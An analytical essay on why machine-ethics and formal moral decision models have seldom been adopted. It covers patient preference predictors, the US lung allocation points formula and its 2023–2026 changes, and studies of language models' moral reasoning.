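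Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that not acting is also a moral decision, in reply to the view that machines should not act autonomously where people have reached no consensus. This is clearly true in a kidney exchange, where the optimiser will choose between tied patients whether or not anyone has agreed how it should. Formal aggregation is therefore harder in one respect, because its designers have to specify in advance who votes, on what scale, and what happens when strong views conflict.

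Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that methods for combining moral judgements move moral choices elsewhere, often where they are hard to see. They discuss a program that must decide whether to censor a famous war photograph of a naked, injured child. Someone has to weigh the photograph's historical importance against the dignity of its subject, a woman who is still alive. Even if the platform polled its users, somebody would still have to choose whom to ask, what to ask them and which voting rule to use, and those choices could determine the answer.

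That is a good reason to publish the method, and a published method is easier to challenge than a committee. Feffer and colleagues could calculate how many disputes a minority would lose because the averaging formula was public, which nobody could do for a committee's private discussions. The food charity's system also explains individual recommendations. It shows how highly each group of stakeholders was predicted to rank the recommended organisation, and which features made it stand out, such as a short drive. The stakeholders themselves decided how much weight each group should have.

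The difficulty of combining moral judgements is a weak explanation for why the best-known models went unused. In two-way crash dilemmas, averaging and voting gave the same answer 98.2% of the time, so the choice between them would rarely have changed what a car did. German and European regulators objected to any weighting by age or sex, and no voting rule could have resolved that objection. The kidney committee never needed a formula for combining its members' values, because it reached its points through discussion and a vote. Only the resulting points had to be precise enough for a computer.

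## Who would authorise such a system, and did anyone need one?

Even a program that measured people's moral judgements accurately and combined them fairly could go unused because nobody had the authority to apply its verdicts or because nobody wanted them.

### The argument from authority

The case for blaming a lack of legitimacy rests on four premises:

1. Anyone who imposes a moral decision on other people needs the right to make it, even if the decision is correct.
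2. Somebody must be answerable for the decision, which means giving reasons for it, taking the blame if it was wrong and making amends where possible.
3. A program has no such right of its own and cannot be answerable, so people or institutions have to supply both.
4. For most of the models built so far, nobody did.

If all four premises are true, nobody could legitimately have let these models make decisions, however good their answers were. The first premise is familiar from ordinary life, where a hospital visitor who knows the best treatment for a stranger still may not order it. But the first three premises apply to any formula, including the points used in the American kidney exchange, which a board approved. They describe the requirements a model must meet before anyone may use it, but don't show that a model can't meet them. The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, which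 is a claim about what institutions did.

Some philosophers think authorisation would not be enough, because autonomous machines create a "responsibility gap". The machine makes some decisions by itself, so its developers and owners are not fully responsible for them, and the machine cannot be responsible either. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan reply that law and convention can close the gap. Dog owners are held responsible for what their dogs do without fully controlling them, and a compulsory tax or insurance scheme could make all users of driverless cars share the cost of the harm the cars cause. Formosa and Ryan accept that this might not satisfy people who want to see a particular person punished.

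Their reply addresses compensation better than explanation. An insurer can pay a dead patient's family, but somebody at the hospital still has to explain why the program put another patient first. A doctor could do that if the program used a published points table, but hardly if it used a neural network like Delphi. The objection is also weaker against programs that only advise. A nurse who consulted MedEthEx would still have been accountable for her actions, but MedEthEx went unused too.

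### What people object to

Psychologists can test whether people accept decisions made by machines, which is a separate question from whether people have reason to accept them. Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), published two years before their study of crash dilemmas, reports nine studies of how people react when a machine decides. In the first six, online participants from the United States and Canada read about a decision by either a person or a machine and rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for that person or machine to decide.

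| Decision | Person decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery, and the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Drone strike, averaged over good and bad outcomes | 3.53 | 1.90 |

In the surgical story, a car has hit a boy called Jason, who faces permanent paralysis. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and the hospital cannot reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. Participants rated HealthComp lower even when Jason recovered, so fear of a bad result cannot fully explain the difference. Bigman and Gray, however, use "aversion" to mean only that people find a machine's decision less acceptable than a person's.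 The machine's rating for driving was close to the middle of the scale, and Dr Jones's rating was also below the middle when Jason died.

Bigman and Gray argued that people object partly because machines seem unable to think or feel. Participants' ratings of these abilities statistically accounted for much of the difference in permissibility between person and machine. One study tested the explanation directly, with less convincing results. HealthComp either spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it did. The expressive version raised the average rating of its capacity to feel from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suggested that an emotional machine might also seem eerie, which would cancel any benefit.

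Limiting HealthComp to advice worked better. When 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's operation, 4 chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr Jones with advice from HealthComp. Greater expertise also worked better, but only when people compared HealthComp directly with the doctor. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% of people preferred HealthComp to Dr Jones, compared with 72% when HealthComp's rate was 95%. When each participant rated only one of the two, a higher success rate made no significant difference, even though everyone had read that doctors averaged 75%.

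The cases were imaginary, and participants had nothing at stake. Their preference for machines that only advise does not fit the history of these programs very well, since advisory ones such as SIROCCO fared no better than the rest.

However, the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* describes a paper by Laakasuo suggesting that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey in the name of a patient's autonomy. The institute was cautious about whether the finding is reliable. If it is, people may object less to a machine that protects a patient's choice than to one that chooses for the patient.

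### Were moral machines necessary?

Perhaps nobody authorised these systems because nobody had a use for them. The best-known argument of this kind is van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that reasons morally about a situation without direct human input at the time. They examined the reasons researchers had given for building such robots and rejected all of them.

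Van Wynsberghe and Robbins based their argument on the distinction between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt somebody, so its handlers train it to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, warns the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the operator makes the decision. They concluded that machines will inevitably enter such situations but need not take over the moral decisions.

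They answered most of the other reasons in a similar way:

- **Preventing harm.** Lifts have door sensors and lawnmowers have guards. A robot that might hurt people needs safety features of the same kind.
- **Coping with complexity.** If engineers cannot predict what a machine will do, they can restrict where it operates. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but it can do no harm on a Go board.
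- **Earning trust.** It is inconsistent to argue that robots need ethics because they are unpredictable and also that ethics will make people trust them.
- **Improving on human judgement.** This assumes a standard of moral truth by which to judge the machine. People who handed over their moral decisions might also lose the skill of making them.

They called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly had ethical reasoning skills.

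Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs only to be safe. They argue that safety is not enough in three kinds of case: when doing nothing would allow harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, and when safety conflicts with another value, such as autonomy. A robot designed only for safety would not rescue somebody who had fallen into a river. A robotic triage nurse would have to decide whom to treat first. A care robot designed only for safety might insist on every dose of medicine, whereas EthEl, the Andersons' pill-reminding program, also takes into account the patient's right to refuse.

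Formosa and Ryan add that a machine needs moral reasoning in these cases only if leaving the judgement to a human would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate. A driverless car about to crash clearly meets this condition. Restricting the cars to closed-off zones would make such emergencies rarer, but would leave people everywhere else exposed to human drivers, whom Formosa and Ryan consider more dangerous.

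This is a good answer to the claim that no machine could ever need moral reasoning, but few of the programs that researchers built meet the condition. EthEl deals with a real conflict between health and autonomy, but it has hours to act, and a deadline set by the doctor would have served almost as well. Driverless cars must act at once, but a general rule can settle the moral question beforehand, as German law partly did by forbidding cars to weight lives by personal characteristics. Engineers can then build the rule in as a constraint, so the car does not have to reason about ethics.

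Demand for a moral model is probably strongest where similar decisions recur, values conflict, and nobody can decide well without a computer. Kidney exchanges meet all three conditions.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's definition also excludes programs that only advise people. Such programs need a different test of demand, which is whether the people making the decision lack something a program could provide.

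### A tool with an obvious use

Families of unconscious patients often need help making decisions for them. About a quarter to a third of adults in hospital cannot make their own decisions when important ones are needed, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026). Somebody else, usually a relative, then has to work out what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) opens with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue feeding her artificially.

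Researchers cannot ask patients like S whether their relatives guessed correctly, so they give competent people imaginary scenarios, such as a coma after a stroke, and ask a relative to predict their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) describes an analysis of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives. In the studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviewed, median agreement was 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. Even 71% may overstate how well relatives know patients' wishes, because if 70% of patients want a treatment, somebody who always guesses yes will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the individual.

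Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. It would use a survey of many people's treatment preferences, and how these varied with characteristics such as age and sex, to predict an individual's choice. People would already have decided to follow the patient's wishes, so the program would only have to estimate them, whereas METHAD balances ethical principles. The predictor should therefore be easier to authorise than most other moral models.

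Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would not respect the patient's autonomy if it was based on other people's answers. The personalised version of 2024 responded to this objection by proposing to adjust a large language model to the individual, using material such as emails, health records, questionnaires and, with permission, social media posts. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues including Rid and Wendler, answers the objections that followed.

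Several objections concern accuracy. Language models can change their answers when someone rewords a question, and people present an edited version of themselves online. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives also make mistakes, and that a model should be compared with them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) reports that about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, which limits how accurate any prediction can be.

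*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that the personalised predictor is unnecessary if the patient left relevant evidence of her wishes and unhelpful if she did not. An example from Earp and colleagues partly supports this. They imagine the program citing an old email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to live on if he could not communicate. The email would be valuable to John's family, but a good search tool could have found it, and the family could have judged its importance themselves. The predictor would contribute more if it could combine many weak clues that no relative would notice, but only testing can establish whether it can.

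The first test of a machine-learning predictor came in September 2025. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, one on information a hospital would probably have, and one on fuller details of personal preferences. All three did better than the participants' own partners, and the best reached 70.6%. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one treatment, and the warning about always guessing yes applies here too.

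*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine in Singapore, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The two percentages come from different tasks, so they do not show that the Singapore system is better. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own design. These results put the preference predictor on the second rung of the ladder of transfer, test against judgement.

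Relatives seem to want such a tool, but they also want control over how it is used. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients, 21 of whom supported the idea. The other five said they would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would likely have chosen. A major theme of the interviews was that relatives should determine how treatment decisions are made, whatever the patient would have preferred. Some interviewees also feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care.

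High accuracy could make this conflict worse. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if the predictor works as well as its supporters hope, families and doctors might have a moral or even legal duty to follow it. Earp and colleagues want the predictor to inform relatives, not replace them. That works if the relatives agree, but in S's case they don't, and a prediction would strengthen one side against the other. Families who disagree need help most, but for them somebody would have to decide how much authority the prediction has.

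### Telling the explanations apart

If a hospital's ethics committee found a predictor accurate but refused to allow it, even though doctors and families were asking for it, that would be evidence that authorisation was the obstacle. If the committee approved it and hardly anyone consulted it, lack of demand would be the better explanation. A trial could test demand directly by offering predictions to a random half of families, then recording how many looked at them and whether the predictions changed any decisions or made the experience less distressing.

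Experiments like Bigman and Gray's could also test whether it matters who authorises the machine. In their surgical stories the machine already had the job of deciding, and people still objected, so permission alone is evidently not enough. But the stories did not specify who had given it. Researchers could write one version in which Jason's parents had agreed in advance, another in which an elected health board had approved the system, and a third in which its manufacturer had simply installed it. Large differences between the ratings would suggest that people care who authorised the machine, and not only that a machine is deciding.

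Lack of demand plausibly explains why EthEl and SIROCCO were not put into practice, but it doesn't explain the preference predictor's case well, because the predictor meets a real need. Lack of authority isn't yet a good explanation for the predictor either, because hospitals had little to authorise for more than a decade after Rid and Wendler proposed it.

That delay suggests a third possibility, that academia rewards proposing and debating such systems more than building and testing them. Before its proposers had a finished prototype, the 2024 proposal drew fifteen responses in one journal and a detailed critique in another, and the critique drew several commentaries of its own. *Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a "race" towards ever more personalised predictors and insists that they must also be clinically relevant. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had noticed in 2018 how much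 funding and media attention moral machines were attracting.

This evidence is weak because none of these sources measured what researchers gain from a paper compared with a trial. Long debate is also reasonable before anyone uses a program to help decide whether a patient should live. A better test would follow grants for moral decision models and a matched set for ordinary medical prediction tools, and compare how many in each group paid for a field trial.

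## Where has a formal model of values been put to use?

Since 9 March 2023, a published formula has ranked patients waiting for donated lungs in the United States. It adds points for urgency, expected benefit, fairness and distance. A committee set the weights after patients and others had said what mattered to them. Like the points in the kidney exchange, the formula does a job nobody could do by hand. It also has more than two years of published results.

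The formula combines medical predictions with moral weights. Half of its points come from predictions of survival, but no medical fact determines that urgency and benefit should count equally, or that a child should get 20 extra points. Anyone can read and dispute these weights.

The formula was also easier to adopt because it replaced an earlier one. Hospitals were already used to a computer's ranking, so nobody had to hand a human decision over to a machine. *Lung Continuous Distribution Six Month Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Weibel, 2023) explains that the old system sorted patients into groups, such as those with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles. It then ranked the patients in each group by a score for urgency and benefit. A patient 251 nautical miles away came after everyone in the nearer group, however ill she was. The new system, called continuous distribution, has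 no groups.

### A score for two patients

OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the points and the formulas behind them. Suppose a pair of lungs becomes available that would suit both Maria and Paul. Maria has type O blood and is 600 nautical miles away. Without a transplant, her predicted survival is half of the next year, and with one it is 60% of the next five years. Paul has type A blood and is 40 miles away. His predictions are 80% of the next year and 80% of the next five. Under the points that applied until May 2026, they would have scored as follows:

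| Attribute | Maximum | Maria | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Expected survival over five years with one | 25 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| Under 18 when registered | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Has donated an organ | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard-to-match blood type | 5 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Antibodies and height | 10 | Same as Paul | Same as Maria |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
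| Total, leaving out antibodies and height | | 32.3 | 31.2 |

Maria comes first, mainly because she gets points for having a blood type compatible with fewer lung donors than Paul's.

The points for urgency are 25 × (25^(1 − s) − 1) / 24, where s is the fraction of the next year that the patient is predicted to survive. Someone with no expected survival gets all 25 points, but Maria, with half a year, gets only 4.2. A straight line would have given her 12.5 and Paul 5. The curve gives high scores only to people who are very close to death, so choosing its shape is a value judgement, just as choosing the weights is.

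### How the committee chose the weights

The designers first worked out how much weight the old rules had implicitly given each factor. UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation* describes how its researchers fitted a simple weighted score to thousands of past rankings. The weighted score's results correlated 80–90% with the real ones. Distance had the most influence, ahead of the score for urgency and benefit, priority for children, and blood type. James Alcorn, a policy strategist at UNOS, said that many people were "shocked" to see how much distance counted.

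The next step, in 2020, was to ask patients and others what should count. They used the analytic hierarchy process, in which each person compares attributes two at a time and judges how much more important one is than the other. Suppose someone judges urgency to be twice as important as benefit and four times as important as distance, and benefit to be twice as important as distance. Weights in the ratio 4:2:1 fit all three answers, so urgency gets 57%, benefit 29% and distance 14%. If she had rated benefit three times as important as distance, no weights would have fitted exactly, so the method would have calculated compromise weights and measured how inconsistent her answers were.

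Nearly 200 people took part, according to UNOS's *New policy to allocate donor lungs takes effect* (2023). They had varied experience of donation and transplants, so they knew more about the subject than the online workers in the kidney surveys, but they did not represent the general public. They also judged attributes in the abstract, and the studies of kidney patients found that the features people call important do not always match the ones they use when they compare two patients.

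The last step was to find out what different weights would do. Committees had usually picked some weights, simulated the results, and revised the weights if they disliked what they saw. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reversed this order, as Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023) describe in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*. The committee could start from the outcomes it wanted, and software would search for weights to produce them:

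1. The team drew many random sets of weights and ran each one through a simulator, which replayed lung allocation with data from 2009 to 2011.
2. They fitted simple equations that predicted each outcome, such as deaths or travel distance, directly from the weights. This avoided running the slow simulator every time.
3. A user set targets, and an optimiser found the weights that came closest to meeting them, within seconds.

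In one demonstration, the user asked for the fewest deaths, a median distance of no more than 200 nautical miles, and a transplant rate for young children at least as high as before. The optimiser found weights that reduced simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) describes a public website where people outside the committee could also change the weights and see how two patients would rank.

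The committee gave distance a weight of 10% because of a graph of simulated deaths against miles travelled. With weights below about 10%, lungs travelled further but hardly any more patients survived, while with higher weights deaths rose quickly. The graph could not show how many miles of travel a life is worth, but the committee barely had to decide that, because members who cared most about logistics and those who cared most about survival could both accept 10%.

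Blood type was harder, since helping type O patients meant fewer transplants for others. The MIT team estimated the effects of 10,000 random sets of weights, and the committee used the results to justify a low weight of 5%. Papalexopoulos and colleagues credit the trade-off analysis with helping to settle both numbers. They do not report how much the 200 participants' answers changed any weight.

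### What happened after March 2023

All the results so far are simulated. Weiss and Weibel compared what actually happened in the six months before and after the change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lung transplants | 1,387 | 1,543 |
| Patients who died waiting or became too ill for a transplant | 111 | 82 |
| The same, per 100 patient-years of waiting | 23 | 17 |
| Transplants for type O patients | 646 | 601 |
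| Median distance in nautical miles | 195 | 353 |
| Median number of hospitals offered the lungs, up to the one that accepted | 4 | 10 |

The improvement lasted for at least a year. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that the rate of deaths and removals for illness fell from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. But in the first six months, more people with diseases of the lungs' blood vessels and more adults between about 5'2" and 5'5" tall died or became too ill.

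It is unclear how much of the overall improvement came from the formula. Weiss and Weibel's monthly figures show that deaths and removals were already falling, from about 22 a month between January and September 2022 to about 18 in the next six months, before they dropped to about 14 under the new system. The supply of donors also grew, according to the 2024 OPTN/SRTR annual report, and extra lungs would save lives under almost any ranking. At a committee meeting in November 2025, an official from HRSA, which oversees the network, also said the benefits were unclear because other things could have contributed to them (OPTN, 2025).

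It is even harder to credit the fall in deaths to the exercise in which people compared attributes. The new policy also abolished the old groups and extended the prediction of survival after a transplant from one year to five. Nobody ran the same system with weights set without the participants' answers, so the fall cannot show that asking them saved anyone.

### Correcting the blood-type points

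The simulations had predicted more transplants for type O patients. OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* (2023) reports that transplants for these patients fell from 308 to 276 in the first three months, although total transplants rose by 15.9%. The simulator had not screened out donors with incompatible blood types, so it overestimated how many lungs type O patients would get. This error may also have distorted the analysis that persuaded the committee to keep the weight for blood type low.

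The network changed the blood-type scale on 27 September 2023. Alcorn wrote in his *Briefing to the OPTN Board of Directors on Continuous Distribution of Organs* (2023) that the correction took less than three months, including public comment, whereas earlier changes to allocation had taken years. He partly credited the points system, which lets a committee adjust one scale without redesigning the rest.

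The correction did not fully solve the problem. A review in May 2025 found that about 14.5% of lungs from type O donors still went to patients with other blood types, who could often have accepted lungs from donors who were not type O (OPTN 2025, minutes). A later review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, also found that type O patients remained at a disadvantage.

### Five points for distance

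The second change was much more controversial. Organisations that recover organs are supposed to offer them to patients in list order, but they sometimes skip people to place an organ faster. In 2024, they placed about 15% of lungs out of order. Hospitals have up to an hour to reply to the first offer and half an hour for each patient after that. One committee member calculated that working through the top 20 patients could therefore take at least 11 hours.

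HRSA linked the rise in skipping to the new system, which had sent lungs further and put more hospitals near the top of each list. In October 2025 the board asked the lung committee to consider changes. The committee looked at simulations of a 15% weight for distance with a steeper penalty between 400 and 1,000 miles. In the simulations, lungs travelled about 100 miles less, and the median number of hospitals among the top 25 places fell from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error.

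All 12 committee members who voted preferred to keep the weight unchanged and continue monitoring, partly because skipping had recently declined without any change in the rules. When the vice chair asked which option they would choose if they had to, nine picked the 15% version and three abstained. Three days later the board adopted that version as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to OPTN (2025). OPTN (2026) describes the decision as a response to a directive from HRSA.

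The change took effect on 7 May 2026. It would put Paul ahead of Maria, by 34.8 points to 32.6, although neither patient's health has changed and neither has moved.

Public comment ran from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN, 2026), so the many people who objected could do so only after the new weights were in use. In comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the directors of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington argued that the change would reduce their patients' access to lungs and had bypassed the normal process. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) accused the board of overriding its own experts. One commenter at a member hospital defended the higher weight, arguing that it might reduce the incentive to wait until patients were desperately ill before giving them a transplant, but accepted that deaths might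 rise in the short term. The measure expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently or replaces it.

Publishing the weights did not prevent a dispute over who should control them, but it let opponents identify the five points that had moved and the patients who would lose as a result. That would have been much harder if the network had quietly given hospitals more discretion.

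### Kidneys, livers and hearts

When the lung system began, UNOS expected similar systems to follow for every other organ, starting with kidneys and pancreases. The plan covered organs from dead donors, not the kidney exchange. According to Alcorn's briefing, by December 2023 the kidney and pancreas committees had been through two rounds of simulation and were refining their weights with MIT's help. The liver committee had held its own exercise to rank values, and the heart committee was at an earlier stage.

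But in September 2023 the board had released the kidney and pancreas committees from a June 2024 deadline. It told them to consider first how the new system would affect the number of organs that went unused or were allocated out of order. The work later stopped. In November 2025 board members were discussing what the lung decision would mean for "unpausing" it, and no known record shows that any other organ had switched by mid-2026.

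### A food charity's voting models

For *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food and drive it to organisations that feed people. A member of staff had to choose a recipient for each donation. The nearest organisation was convenient for the driver, but another might be in a poorer area or have waited longer for a delivery.

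Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built models of their own views. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation, and software learned a model from their answers. They could also write their own scoring rule and decide whether it or the learned model represented them better. This step addresses a weakness of the kidney surveys, whose participants never saw the weights researchers derived from their choices.

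When a donation arrived, the system combined the models' rankings using the Borda count, and a person chose from the top recommendations. The participants had given the charity's staff the most influence.

Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. When the researchers ran the system on past donations, it distributed food more fairly than the staff had. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the staff made decisions. These results are encouraging, but there were few participants, and they had helped design the system they were judging. A test on past donations also cannot show whether drivers would have accepted the new trips.

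It is unclear whether the charity kept using the system. There is no known record of routine use, so it ranks with the models that got only as far as being tested against human judgement.

### What the adopted system had

The table compares these two systems with two that stalled.

| | US lung allocation | WeBuildAI | Surveyed kidney weights | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Federal law gives the network the task | The charity controls its own deliveries | None | None |
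| Attributes | Medical need and benefit, childhood, past donation, distance | Need, distance, past deliveries | Age, drinking, other illness | Include sex, fitness and social status |
| People asked | Nearly 200 people with experience of transplants | Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff | Paid online workers | Anyone who visited the website |
| Overall effects shown before the choice | Yes, in simulations | Partly, through sample recommendations | No | No |
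| Who can change the weights | The board, with advice from a committee | The participants, during the project | The researchers | The researchers |

The attributes a model uses can affect whether it is adopted. Papalexopoulos and colleagues write that allocation should give patients a fair chance regardless of factors such as age, lifestyle or social status. Points for not drinking would break that rule, so a committee could hardly have adopted the kidney survey's weights unchanged, even if it had liked the method. It is less clear whether the lung score breaks the rule on age. It gives no points for being 30 rather than 70, but it uses age to help predict survival, so older patients can still lose points for their age.

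Showing people the overall effects of their choices also changes what they are being asked to judge. The lung committee could see roughly how many people would die under each weight and which groups would wait longer, whereas participants in the kidney survey could not know that their answers would mostly affect hard-to-match patients. The blood-type error shows the risk in this approach, since a committee can choose carefully between outcomes that the simulator has predicted wrongly.

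Of the five points, the legal mandate looks the most important. The other formula in routine use, the points system in the American kidney exchange, had the same mandate, but the committee that created it did not survey the public. WeBuildAI had suitable attributes, asked the people affected and let them revise their models, but there is no record of its routine use. That suggests these features are not enough by themselves, although a small charity may also have lacked the money or staff to maintain the software.

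Two or three cases can only suggest causes, and the two adoptions are not independent, because both formulas belong to the same network. That network already had national data, matching software and hospitals obliged to follow its rules, any of which could explain the adoptions as well as the mandate does. The plan for kidneys from dead donors is a useful check because it had the same mandate, the same framework and help from the same university. It still stalled after the board began to worry about unused kidneys and skipped patients.

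## Do language models generalise where earlier systems failed?

The American lung formula only ranks patients for a pair of lungs, and nobody needs it to do more. The builders of care robots and Delphi wanted their systems to give sound answers in situations nobody had planned for, but the systems often failed to do so, as Delphi's answers about genocide showed.

Failure to generalise explains only part of why so few models reached practice. It stopped the early programs from becoming general advisers, or robots that could cope with an ordinary day in a care home, but it doesn't explain why nobody used the narrow programs for narrow tasks. MedEthEx gave the accepted answer in every case it could represent, and it still went unused. The formulas for kidneys and lungs are just as narrow, and hospitals rely on them.

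Large language models have largely overcome the narrowness of earlier systems. A nurse can describe a refused antibiotic in her own words, mention the relatives at the bedside, and get an answer. The same model can also discuss a broken promise or a driverless car. Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that researchers used to think machines would need a programmed moral theory or some special way of learning values. Training on internet text, followed by training on instructions and human feedback, turned out to be enough for at least some moral reasoning.

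Being able to read any case is not the same as judging it well, though, and researchers disagree about how well the models judge.

### Good answers and good reasons

Suppose a model advises the nurse to accept the patient's refusal, and the ethicists agree. The model may have based its advice on the decision being fully his own, or on a learned pattern that the word "religious" usually goes with "respect his wishes". Either method would give the right answer here, but if his family were pressing him to refuse, only the first would take that pressure into account.

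In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, published in Nature in February 2026, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities argued that existing tests establish only moral performance, not moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, describes their argument and interviews a co-author, the philosopher Joshua May. Haas and colleagues think competence matters partly because it is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well across very many cases. They identify three difficulties in testing for it.

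*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the "facsimile problem" as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. That data includes the standard dilemmas and much of what philosophers have written about them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases designed to expose a system that merely gives the answers people are likely to want. In one of their examples, artificial insemination makes a father his child's half-brother, as could happen if a man gave sperm to his infertile son. A model that matched this to the nearest familiar pattern might condemn it as incest, although no relatives have had sex, whereas a model that reasoned about it would consider other questions, perhaps what the parents should tell the child.

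Another difficulty is that many considerations bear on a moral question at once, while many other details are irrelevant. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if you are planning her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would vary both kinds of detail and check that only the relevant ones change the answer. It would also vary the format, since researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

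The last difficulty, pluralism, is that norms differ between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues suggest that addressing this may need an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. In older results collected in MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, GPT-4 scored about as well as graduate students on a standard test of moral reasoning in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, but the ChatGPT of the time did no better than chance in Hindi. GPT-4 also exaggerated majority opinion. On Moral Machine dilemmas where people spared the favoured side about 80% of the time, it did so more than 95% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but this exaggeration is worth watching for in newer ones, because if millions of people consult a single model, its nearly uniform answers could replace the public's varied judgements.

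May did not think that the AI systems of early 2026 had moral competence, though he thought later ones might.

### Facts that nobody has highlighted

One published test case concerns Thanh, a policeman who "faces a moral dilemma" because a scheme to remove graffiti would cover up murals of artistic value. The description labels the situation a dilemma and includes only what is at stake, omitting everything else about Thanh's day. Its writer has therefore already recognised the dilemma and picked out the morally relevant facts, as the nurse had to do for MedEthEx.

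In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) with and without this help. In their first experiment, the models and some members of the public answered 12 published cases, including Thanh's. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs on five questions: which answer better identified the morally important features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion, and recognised what further information would help. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any question, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

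For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new cases, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek now did significantly worse than members of the public at identifying the important features, while the other three models did about as well. The differences were fairly small. The researchers estimated that a judge would have preferred Claude's list of features to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

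Kilov and colleagues used only the best human answer to each case in their comparison, which made the humans harder to beat. They also recruited professional philosophers for the second experiment, and the judges rated the philosophers no higher than anyone else on any question. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help with cases like these, or perhaps members of the public can't tell when it has. If they can't, other findings that rely on the public's ratings are also in doubt. For example, May mentions research in which many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The AI's advice impressed those readers, but they may not have been good judges of it.

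Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put a short, emotional but irrelevant story before each question, such as one about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. In cases with an obvious right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose that answer by more than 30% on average. Neutral and pleasant stories lowered it too, so much of the drop was probably a reaction to having any extra text. GPT-4.1, a far larger model, was less affected. The stories had no significant effect on how it judged other people's behaviour, although unpleasant ones did affect its own choices in the obvious cases.

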